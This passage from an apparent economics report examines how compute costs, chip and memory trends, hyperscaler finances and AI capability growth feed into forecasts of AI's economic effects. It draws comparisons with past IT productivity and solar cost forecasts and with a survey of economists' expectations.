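Memory is an especially difficult constraint because it improves so slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's chips at the kind of arithmetic AI uses has doubled every 1.4 years since the mid-2000s, while the size and bandwidth of their memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over ten years, that makes arithmetic about 130 times faster, but memory size and bandwidth each only about eight times greater. A model that has to fetch its parameters from memory for each word it writes gains much less from a new chip than the chip's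 advertised arithmetic speed suggests.

Memory has also become scarce. Three companies make most of it. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies saw them gain unprecedented power over prices in spring 2026, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). If memory prices rise faster than processors improve, a dollar can buy less computing than it did the year before.

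Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year on average, but progress nearly stalled from 2023 to mid-2024, when the increase was only 6% a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. Epoch AI's series ends in late 2025, before the memory shortage, and includes only the price of the chip, not the server or building around it.

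For companies that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the decline in computing costs reversed in 2026. The hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30%, so a dollar rented 23% less computing on the same hardware. This looks more like a shortage than an end to technical progress, and prices should ease as new factories open. But a model that lowers the cost of compute by a fixed percentage every year will miss such price rises, which come when demand is strongest.

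Chip prices could also fall faster than the chips improve. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip in Epoch AI's data, largely because Google pays its supplier's price while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would rise sharply across the market, but only once, and a forecaster who treated that rise as a trend would overestimate later gains.

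### Who pays

The cloud companies used to pay for new data centres with cash from their existing businesses, but that cash now barely covers the cost. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) for the four largest spenders fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of chip systems for sale.

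Investors have begun to object to rising spending. Alphabet's shares fell by 7% in July when it raised its spending plans for the third time that year, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). In October, Amazon's results disappointed investors even though its managers talked of a trillion dollars in yearly cloud revenue within a decade.

If the companies could spend only their operating cash flow, their spending would grow by 23% a year and the computing power they buy would grow about 1.8-fold a year. To grow faster, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Fortune (2026) reports a JPMorgan forecast that their capital spending will exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027, while their operating cash flow will be a little over $900 billion. The bank expects highly rated companies to issue more than $2.1 trillion of debt for data centres over five years,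 so lenders seem willing to fund them for now.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of purchases. Alphabet's commitments have grown almost eightfold in a year. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. These commitments make a sudden stop expensive, but dividing the total by a few years would not give annual AI spending, because it includes such long leases as well as energy, films and consumer gadgets.

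Lenders' willingness to keep lending depends on what AI earns. Google expects its servers to last six years and its buildings seven to forty, and it spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networks. If all four companies divide their $740 billion the same way and the buildings last 20 years on average, the equipment and buildings they pay for in 2026 will lose about $93 billion of their value each year. Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to a reported $45 billion by May, but that is before costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. But the new data centres also serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and AI sales that grow fivefold in a few months can quickly catch up with large costs.

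Spending, chips and power can't grow at such a pace for long. At the tenfold annual growth that Anthropic achieved in 2025, sales of $45 billion would exceed world output in under four years. Investment in the early 2030s depends on how large the market is when growth slows, which in turn depends on how much work AI can do by then. Epoch AI's cash flow projection leaves this out and extends both trends, so it can't show whether AI revenue would fund its expansion.

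### What slower compute would do to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach particular levels of capability if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by METR's time horizon at 50% success.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, except that the research input is the compute spent on experiments. Better algorithms therefore also need more compute. After a short adjustment period, this gives

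g(time horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The ratio λ/β is the growth in efficiency that each percentage point of growth in experimental compute brings. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

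The test used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The trend flattens a little among the largest models.

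One projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030 and assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys will keep rising at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps to its old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to come after the slowdown. If returns to compute flatten as in the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate grows from two years to seven.

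The result depends on the assumption that researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the kind of software explosion Davidson has studied. When they add human researchers, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version has no AI researchers. In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow the trend only "somewhat", because companies would put more effort into algorithms.

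Events since then have also cast doubt on the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, but from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the time horizon doubled about every four and a half months. Compute growth did not speed up to match, so something the model leaves out must have contributed, such as reinforcement learning or AI's help with research.

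The faster trend changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. On the headline measure, Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of fourteen and a half hours in February 2026. If a working month is 167 hours, month-long tasks are three and a half doublings away. At the recent pace, models would reach them in mid-2027, before any slowdown in 2028. At 80% reliability, the same model could complete tasks of about an hour, and that length has doubled more slowly, about every 5.3 months since GPT-4. At that reliability, month-long tasks are about 7.4 doublings away, and models would reach them in the spring of 2029, or more than a year later if slower compute growth halved the pace from the start of 2028. Employers mostly need the higher reliability, so a slowdown is more likely to delay the economic effects than the headline milestone.

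### Three, ten and thirty years

Over three years, extending recent trends is reasonable. Most of the sites that will open by 2029 must be under way within a year or so, and the companies have already signed many of the contracts. If purchases of computing power grow by between 1.8 times a year, the limit set by cash flow, and today's 2.5 times, they will be 6 to 16 times as large after three years. An economist can use that range as an input, rather than have the model generate it, and lose little. A financial crisis could still push growth below the range.

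Over ten years, the budget share and the chips need separate forecasts. Suppose AI spending rises from 0.62% of world output to 5% and stays there, while output grows by 3% a year. Annual purchases of computing power then rise by

8.1 × 1.34 × 54 ≈ 590 times

where the three factors are the budget share, economic growth and chip performance per dollar. Extending today's 2.5 times a year gives about 9,500. The difference is 1.2 factors of ten, and in GATE, where each tenfold increase in effective compute automates 15% of tasks, it would leave some 18% of all tasks to people.

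The ceiling on spending matters less in this calculation than how fast chips improve. Raising the ceiling from 2% of world output to 10% raises the result fivefold. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for price-performance growth runs from 36% to 66% a year, which over ten years would make chips 22 to 160 times better value, a range of about sevenfold. Forecasters who argue about how much spending investors will tolerate are probably giving too little attention to memory, profit margins and chip design.

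None of these rates can be extended unchanged for thirty years. At 49% growth a year, chips would be 100,000 times better value for money after 29 years, which is the most that GATE allows for today's type of chip. AI's share of spending would have reached its ceiling long before then, after which compute could grow only through better chips and a larger economy. How fast chips improve and the economy grows depends on how much work AI has taken over, including chip design. A thirty-year path for compute therefore contains an implicit forecast of AI's effect on economic growth, even when an economist takes the path from someone else's trend line.

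## How technology extrapolations have fared in economic forecasts

Around 2000, several economists based forecasts of US productivity growth on how fast computers were getting cheaper as chips improved. Chips then improved for another decade at least as fast as most of the projections assumed, but from the middle of that decade productivity grew half as fast as before.

### How computers entered the growth accounts

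Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, measured what computers added to growth by multiplying two numbers:

contribution = computers' share of income × growth of the stock of computers

In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Oliner and Sichel did not find this puzzling, because computers were still too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year, but hardware accounted for only 1.4% of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

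Nobody reports what a computer earns, so economists inferred it by assuming that all kinds of capital bring the same net return. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30% of its value to depreciation and another 34% because new ones were getting cheaper. To also give its owner a net return of 4%, it had to earn 68% of its value in a year. Fast-falling prices therefore increase the weight of each dollar of computers in the accounts. The method also assumes that firms were right to buy the computers, so it can't detect a wasteful boom.

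Computer prices fell by 15% a year in the early 1990s and by 28% a year from 1995 to 1998, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh's *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000). Firms responded by buying far more computers. Oliner and Sichel estimate that using information technology and producing computers more efficiently explained about two thirds of the pickup in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s.

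Jorgenson and Stiroh stressed that cheaper chips raise productivity in two ways. Computer makers get more output from the same inputs, which raises TFP, and other firms give each worker more equipment, which raises output per hour. If chip progress slowed, both gains would shrink. They still considered the CBO's projection of 2.3% annual productivity growth from 1999 to 2010 optimistic but reasonable.

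### What the projections got wrong

In *Projecting Productivity Growth*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002) took their assumptions about chip progress from the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap. Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, made what they called "structured guesses" based on different rates of chip progress. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh raised their projection in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, which used data through 2003, and kept the higher figure in *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (2006).

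*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) provides the data to check the projections. Productivity grew by 3.06% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.56% a year from 2004 to 2012. The last column of the table combines these two averages to approximate growth over each projection's period.

| Projection | Expected growth per year | Approximate actual growth |
|---|---|---|
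| CBO, January 2000 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2002 | 2.2% (range 1.3% to 2.9%) | 1.9% |
| Oliner and Sichel, 2002 | 2% to 2.75% | 1.9% |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, data through 2003 | 2.6% | 1.6% to 2012 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2006 | 2.6% | 1.6% to 2012 |

The earliest projection came closest, but only because its period included five years of fast growth and six of slow growth. The later forecasters had seen more of the boom and did worse. Jorgenson and colleagues use a broader measure of output that includes the services of homes and household goods. Productivity grew more slowly on that measure in the late 1990s, so their misses may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

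The chip forecast itself accounts for little of the uncertainty in the 2002 projection. Its optimistic and pessimistic cases differ by 1.6 percentage points a year. Putting their assumptions through their formula one at a time divides the gap as follows:

- productivity in making IT: 0.2 points
- TFP in the rest of the economy: 0.3 points
- how quickly firms switch to short-lived, high-return equipment such as computers: 1.1 points

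Cheaper chips encourage that switch, so they matter more than the first line implies. But even someone who knew exactly how fast chips would improve would have had to guess how firms would respond.

### Better chips, slower growth

Byrne and colleagues found that chip technology had barely slowed. From 1993 to 2003, the industry took 1.9 years on average to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, and from 2003 to 2012 it took 2.3 years. Before 1993 it had taken three. The economic contribution fell all the same:

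| Percentage points per year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Contribution of using and producing IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Contribution of TFP growth in other business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Part of the fall in IT's contribution came from companies moving production abroad. The share of US business output from computer hardware, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% after 2000. American firms could still use better chips made elsewhere, but the efficiency gains in making them no longer counted towards US productivity.

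TFP growth outside IT fell by almost as much. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, had already found that IT contributed less after 2000, although productivity was still growing quickly. A forecaster who attributed the whole boom to IT would have missed the TFP growth elsewhere and had no reason to expect it to fall.

By 2013 professional forecasters had cut their average projection of annual productivity growth from 2.3% to 1.9%. Byrne and colleagues chose 1.8%, with a range from 0.9% to 2.8%. Their central figure has held up well, since the Yale team that built a scenario from survey answers puts growth over the past decade at 1.8% a year. But Byrne and colleagues got that figure by setting every assumption at the middle of its range, so its accuracy is weak evidence that they had the causes right.

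*Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their study, points out that productivity growth also slowed at a similar stage of electrification and then sped up. The ten-year average of 1.8% is only slightly above the rate from 2004 to 2012, so computers have not yet produced a comparable second surge, unless it is too recent to show in the average.

### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

Forecasting what a technology will cost is easier than forecasting what it will do to productivity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method on 53 technologies. It treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

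y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because next year's change starts from this year's cost, whereas in an ordinary trend line a bad year has no effect on the next.

A forecaster can also misjudge the drift. With m past yearly changes to estimate it from, and shocks of typical size K, the standard deviation of the forecast error after τ years is

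K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from error in the drift. The second grows faster, so over long periods the length of the historical record matters a great deal. The table shows the factor by which cost could typically turn out above or below the forecast if yearly shocks are about 20%:

| Years ahead | With 20 years of data | With 5 years of data |
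|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 18 |

Epoch AI's growth rate for chip performance per dollar starts in 2023, so a thirty-year extrapolation of it would fall in the last column or beyond.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting costs from many past dates, using only data from before each date. Once they allowed for each technology's volatility and for the forecast horizon, the errors followed nearly the same distribution across technologies. They also found that shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next, which makes errors larger than the simple formula predicts, and they adjusted for this. They could then attach probabilities to forecasts. In 2015 they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

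Extrapolation works for technologies that have a trend. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while coal cost about the same as in 1890 and nuclear power had become two or three times more expensive. Expert opinion was no more reliable than extrapolation, and for several decades forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### Time or effort as the cause

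A forecaster can link falling costs to the calendar or to production. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls with cumulative production, x:

cost = c·x^(−w)

where c and w are constants. Moore's law makes technology exogenous and Wright's law makes it endogenous, so this is an older version of the choice between assuming a path for AI capability and deriving one from compute.

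Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production of solar energy grows by 44% a year and costs fall by 10% a year, then costs fall by 18% with each doubling of cumulative production, and both laws fit equally well. But if growth in cumulative production drops to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only 2.7% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. After ten years, the cost forecast from Wright's law is more than twice as high as the one from Moore's law.

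*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the forecast errors of Moore's law and Wright's law when each is fitted to only five years of changes. In the vast majority of cases, the errors are in the same direction and of similar size. Making technology endogenous therefore did little to improve accuracy across these technologies. It matters most when investment departs from its past pattern, which rarely happens in the data.

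Wright's law also doesn't prove that production causes costs to fall, because cheaper products sell better and research spending usually rises along with output. Estimates of what extra compute does for AI have the same weakness, since models with more compute also tend to have newer methods.

### Solar costs in models that had the right feedback

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared solar costs with 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models, the kind of climate model that GATE imitates. The average projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, so systems ended the decade at about a quarter of the cost in the average projection.

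Many of these models already used Wright's law. Without further constraints, though, a planner with perfect foresight would build an implausible amount of solar power immediately, because solar becomes cheap once the world has built enough of it. Modellers prevented this by limiting how fast solar could spread and by adding floor costs, below which the price could never fall. Real prices repeatedly fell below these floors. A forecast of 2020 solar costs made in 2010 with plain Wright's law was far more accurate than the models' forecasts.

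GATE has the same problem with the opposite result. Its planner also foresees the benefits of scale, and its default adjustment costs are too weak to stop it spending $25 trillion on AI in the first year. Both models included the feedback, but each forecast depended on limits to investment that the modellers had little evidence for. An economist who makes AI capability endogenous should expect to work as hard on those limits as on the scaling law.

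Way and colleagues tested a version of Wright's law with error margins on about 6,000 past forecasts covering 50 technologies. The errors closely matched what the method predicted, up to 20 years ahead. Forecasters can still miss sudden changes in supply. According to pv magazine, a later comparison of 40 studies of renewable energy and batteries found that a few tracked solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge that followed when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became much cheaper.

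### Forecasts of AI so far

Recent forecasters of AI have mostly underestimated progress, as the solar modellers did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

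Todd was more bullish than most, yet he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be only 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Revenue is the more useful test for an economist because customers pay only for work they expect to be worth the price.

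Forecasts based on compute growth have missed in both directions. GATE's planner invests far more in 2025 than companies did, while the length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues' rule predicted. The AI Futures Project has pushed back its date for fully automated coding, but that revision doesn't show which date is right.

Errors in different parts of a forecast can partly cancel. A model that overestimates investment and underestimates the capability each dollar brings might still give the right date for some milestone. Forecasters have to score spending, compute and capability separately to find out whether the model works.

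### Looking for AI in the productivity data

Revenue of $100 billion is large for two companies, but it is less than 0.1% of world output. Even if customers got three dollars' worth of work for every dollar they paid, the value of that work would be only about 0.25% of world output. As with computers in the early 1990s, a technology can grow extremely fast for years before its share of the economy is large enough to affect total output.

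National statistics are too noisy to settle most of the disagreement about AI's contribution so far. Suppose productivity growth typically varies by 1 percentage point from year to year around a known trend. Its average over n years then has a margin of 1/√n points, and an extra boost of b points stands out by two such margins after (2/b)² years:

| Forecast | Added growth per year | Years before the data could show it |
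|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 points | About 1,100 |
| CBO | 0.1 points | 400 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | 9 |
| Anthropic's first estimate | 1.8 points | 1 to 2 |

Even this is too hopeful, because nobody knows the underlying trend. The trend shifted by 1.5 percentage points twice between 1995 and 2004, and Byrne and colleagues conclude that almost all analysts missed the big shifts. One statistical model they cite gave a 75% range for growth five years ahead of just below zero to about 4%, which is wide enough to include every forecast in the table.

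The 1.8% average for the past decade is a poor test too, since most of those years came before firms used generative AI. A boost as large as Anthropic's estimate would double that rate, so a few years of ordinary growth with wide adoption would be strong evidence against that estimate but no evidence against Acemoglu's.

Statisticians also revise the data. In July 2001 they substantially lowered their estimates of US growth for 1999 and 2000, after many economists had published explanations of the original figures. Prices are even harder to measure. The official index for microprocessors barely fell in 2012, while a Federal Reserve index that adjusted differently for performance fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011.

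The choice of price index can change what seems to have caused a boom. Using official prices, Jorgenson and Stiroh attribute 0.44 of the 0.99 percentage points of TFP growth from 1995 to 1998 to IT production. If prices for software and communications equipment fell at the fastest estimated rates, IT production accounts for all of that growth. To build a price index for AI, statisticians would need to measure how much its answers improve from year to year.

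### A falling price and a growing capability

In computing and solar power, the technology trend lasted longer than cautious people expected. The serious errors came from assumptions that forecasters added to the trend, such as that solar prices would not fall below a certain level, or that productivity would grow quickly for as long as chips kept getting faster. This record favours extrapolating the fall in the price of computing, with wide margins of error, over assuming that it will soon stop.

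Farmer and Lafond's work is less helpful for forecasting capability. They studied unit costs because they had the data and could compare them across technologies. A dollar per watt means the same in 1980 and 2020. A score of 94% on FrontierMath, by contrast, leaves almost no room for further gains on that test, although AI may continue to improve. There is also no dataset of 50 earlier technologies that shows how often machines learned new kinds of work when forecasters expected them to. The error formula works for chip prices in a compute-centric model, but not for a threshold such as Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP.

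A price trend mainly helps an economist judge how quickly firms will adopt what AI can already do. The size of any further economic gain depends on which tasks AI learns next, and past cost curves offer little evidence about that.

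## How much of the disagreement comes from the capability assumption

Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1% a year to productivity, while GATE's economy can grow by 30% a year. The two calculations also differ in many other ways, so their results alone can't show how much of the gap comes from their assumptions about AI's capabilities. A better test is to change only that assumption in each, by putting much stronger AI into Acemoglu's formula and stopping AI from improving in GATE.

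### Stronger AI in Acemoglu's formula

Suppose AI could do 50% of US work instead of 20%, firms found it profitable to automate 60% of that work instead of 23%, and they saved 50% of the labour cost instead of 27%. These values are only illustrative, but all of them are far above Acemoglu's. With labour's share of costs still at 53.5%, the gain over ten years is

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.535 = 0.080

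An 8% gain over ten years is twelve times Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it adds less than 0.8% a year to TFP growth. Some of the increase doesn't come from more capable AI, because the share of work worth automating also depends on prices and on how firms are organised. If that share is set back to 23%, the gain falls to 3.1%.

Even with the most extreme inputs, where AI can do all work, firms automate all of it and labour costs fall to zero, the formula gives only 53.5% over the decade, or 4.4% a year. It therefore rules out explosive growth whatever inputs an economist chooses. The formula values the labour that AI saves at today's cost, so it can't represent AI workers who far outnumber the existing workforce. Those extra workers produce most of the growth in GATE.

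### Why the formula fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem, on which the formula depends, is exact only for very small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended it to larger ones. Under the original theorem, two industries with equal sales matter equally to the economy, but this may not hold when the changes are large. If restaurants and power stations had the same sales and each lost half of its output, the lost electricity would do more damage, because most of the economy needs power to operate but could carry on without restaurant meals.

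In a simple economy with two groups of tasks, where workers stay in their jobs, the extended rule is

change in ln Y ≈ s·d − ½·s·(1−s)·(1/σ − 1)·d²

where s is the first group's share of spending, d is the change in the logarithm of its output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Hulten's theorem gives only the first term. When σ is below one, the second term lowers output whether d is positive or negative, so the theorem overstates gains and understates losses. If s and σ are both one half, doubling the first group's output raises total output by 33%, while the theorem predicts 41%. Halving it cuts total output by 33%, while the theorem predicts 29%.

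Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. They also calculated that the growing weight of slow-improving industries reduced total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

By itself, this correction makes the gains from AI smaller. But the formula also leaves out the extra output from workers whom AI frees for other tasks. The table compares the formula's results with exact results when AI affects 30% of the economy's work, as in the rerun. The first row uses the rerun's 27% cut in the total cost of that work (0.50 × 0.535). The second row assumes AI does the work for free and in unlimited quantity.

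| Cost saving | Formula | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move | Elasticity 2/3, workers stay | Elasticity 2/3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 8% | 7.5% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 100% | 30% | 17% | 66% | 104% | 192% |

The formula is accurate enough in the first row. Acemoglu's method gives a small gain there because AI affects less than a third of the economy and only halves labour costs in that part, and an exact calculation gives nearly the same result. In the second row, the exact gain could be about half the formula's figure or more than six times as large. So once AI can do a large share of work without people, economists need a full model of how tasks combine, rather than just bigger numbers in the formula.

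### GATE with capability frozen

The GATE runs described earlier all let AI take on more tasks over time, so the results of the opposite test have to come from the model's equations. Suppose AI stops learning new tasks at some share f of all tasks, while chips and algorithms keep improving until it can do those tasks in unlimited quantity. Ordinary capital eventually grows in line with output. With *GATE*'s default elasticity, output then rises by a factor of

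[1/(1−f)]^2.54 if displaced workers move to other tasks, or [1/(1−f)]^1.54 if they can't.

The table measures this rise from an economy without any AI and spreads it over ten years.

| Share of tasks at which AI stops | Output, workers can't move | Output, workers move | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.18 times | 1.31 times | 1.6% to 2.7% |
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 5.6% to 9.5% |
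| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 11% to 19% |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times | 43% to 79% |

GATE starts with AI doing 10% of tasks. If AI never learned to do more, unlimited computing power would raise output by at most 31%, and by less in practice because AI already does some of that work. Growth in output per person would then stop, because the model holds all other technology constant. In this case, GATE's long-run growth forecast would be lower than the CBO's, and an economist would have to add ordinary productivity growth to GATE before comparing the two.

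Holding capability fixed also breaks the feedback through investment. If the planner spent a fixed share of output on chips, 31% higher output would buy 31% more chips, but the extra chips would have no new tasks to do.

Freezing AI capability leads to slow growth only when it is frozen at a low level. In the last row, capability is frozen and growth is still explosive, although no real economy could build that much computing power in ten years. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, once AI can do every kind of necessary work, output grows as fast as compute without any further gain in capability.

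Progress could halt. According to research that *GATE* cites, the time it takes to move data during training could severely limit runs above about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from its starting point in 2025, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. Better algorithms could still make a run of that size more effective.

Korinek and Suh ran the same test inside a single model, using three scenarios that differ in how fast AI takes over tasks (summarised in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). When some tasks always remain too complex for AI, growth stays near its usual rate. When AI can do everything within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. When it takes only five years, growth soon reaches about 18% as well. The growth rate therefore depends on whether AI eventually does all the work, and the speed of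 progress mostly affects when fast growth starts.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

According to the models, very capable AI should have large effects, but many economists doubt this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested these beliefs in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

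Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

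The scenarios described only what AI could do, and work counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents were reminded that regulation or practical difficulties could delay AI's use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, first across all scenarios and then for the rapid-progress scenario alone.

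| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025–29, economists' median forecast for economic growth was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Even when Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid progress, they expected growth to be only about a percentage point higher than otherwise. Forecasts for 2025–29 are a weak test, since most of that period comes before AI reaches the abilities in the rapid scenario. Those for 2045–49 are a better one, because the economy would have had at least 14 years to adapt. Economists still expected 3.5% growth, although their median estimate of the chance of growth above 7% was 10%.

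The economists' forecast is consistent with a model that has strong bottlenecks. An extra percentage point of growth a year for 20 years makes the economy 22% larger, which is close to the 19% gain in output that Jones and Tonetti calculate from unlimited AI in all cognitive work. But the rapid scenario also includes very capable robots, so the economists must expect slow adoption or bottlenecks outside human work.

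In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, and also cited ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, they expected workers to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

The respondents may not represent economists as a whole. They were younger and more often European than the people the researchers invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed little. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards those rates.

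Respondents might also give rapid progress a higher probability now. They already did in a separate panel survey in February 2026, but their economic forecasts were much the same. If economists raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and kept their growth forecasts for each scenario unchanged, their expected growth for 2045–49 would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

### Splitting the disagreement

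Karger and colleagues used the answers to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's growth forecasts, combined the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts:

| Source of variance in economists' GDP growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
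| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The standard deviation of all the growth forecasts for 2025–29 is about 1.5 percentage points. Disagreement about growth within a scenario corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and disagreement about the likelihood of the scenarios to less than 0.1. The last figure is small because the middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7% and 20%, and they expected it to add about one point to growth. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only 0.13 points.

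The split understates disagreement about AI progress because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Economists gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so the researchers had to infer the rest. The economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, which the middle half put between 17% and 60%. A rough calculation from that range and the 0.6-point difference between the slow and moderate growth forecasts would raise the 0.3% for 2025–29 to about 2%, still far below 16%.

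Another problem is that two economists can interpret the same scenario label differently. One might expect AI in the rapid scenario to barely pass the threshold, while another expects it to go far beyond. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so disagreement about AI progress over the following 20 years counts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are ambiguous but think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive AI and slower robots.

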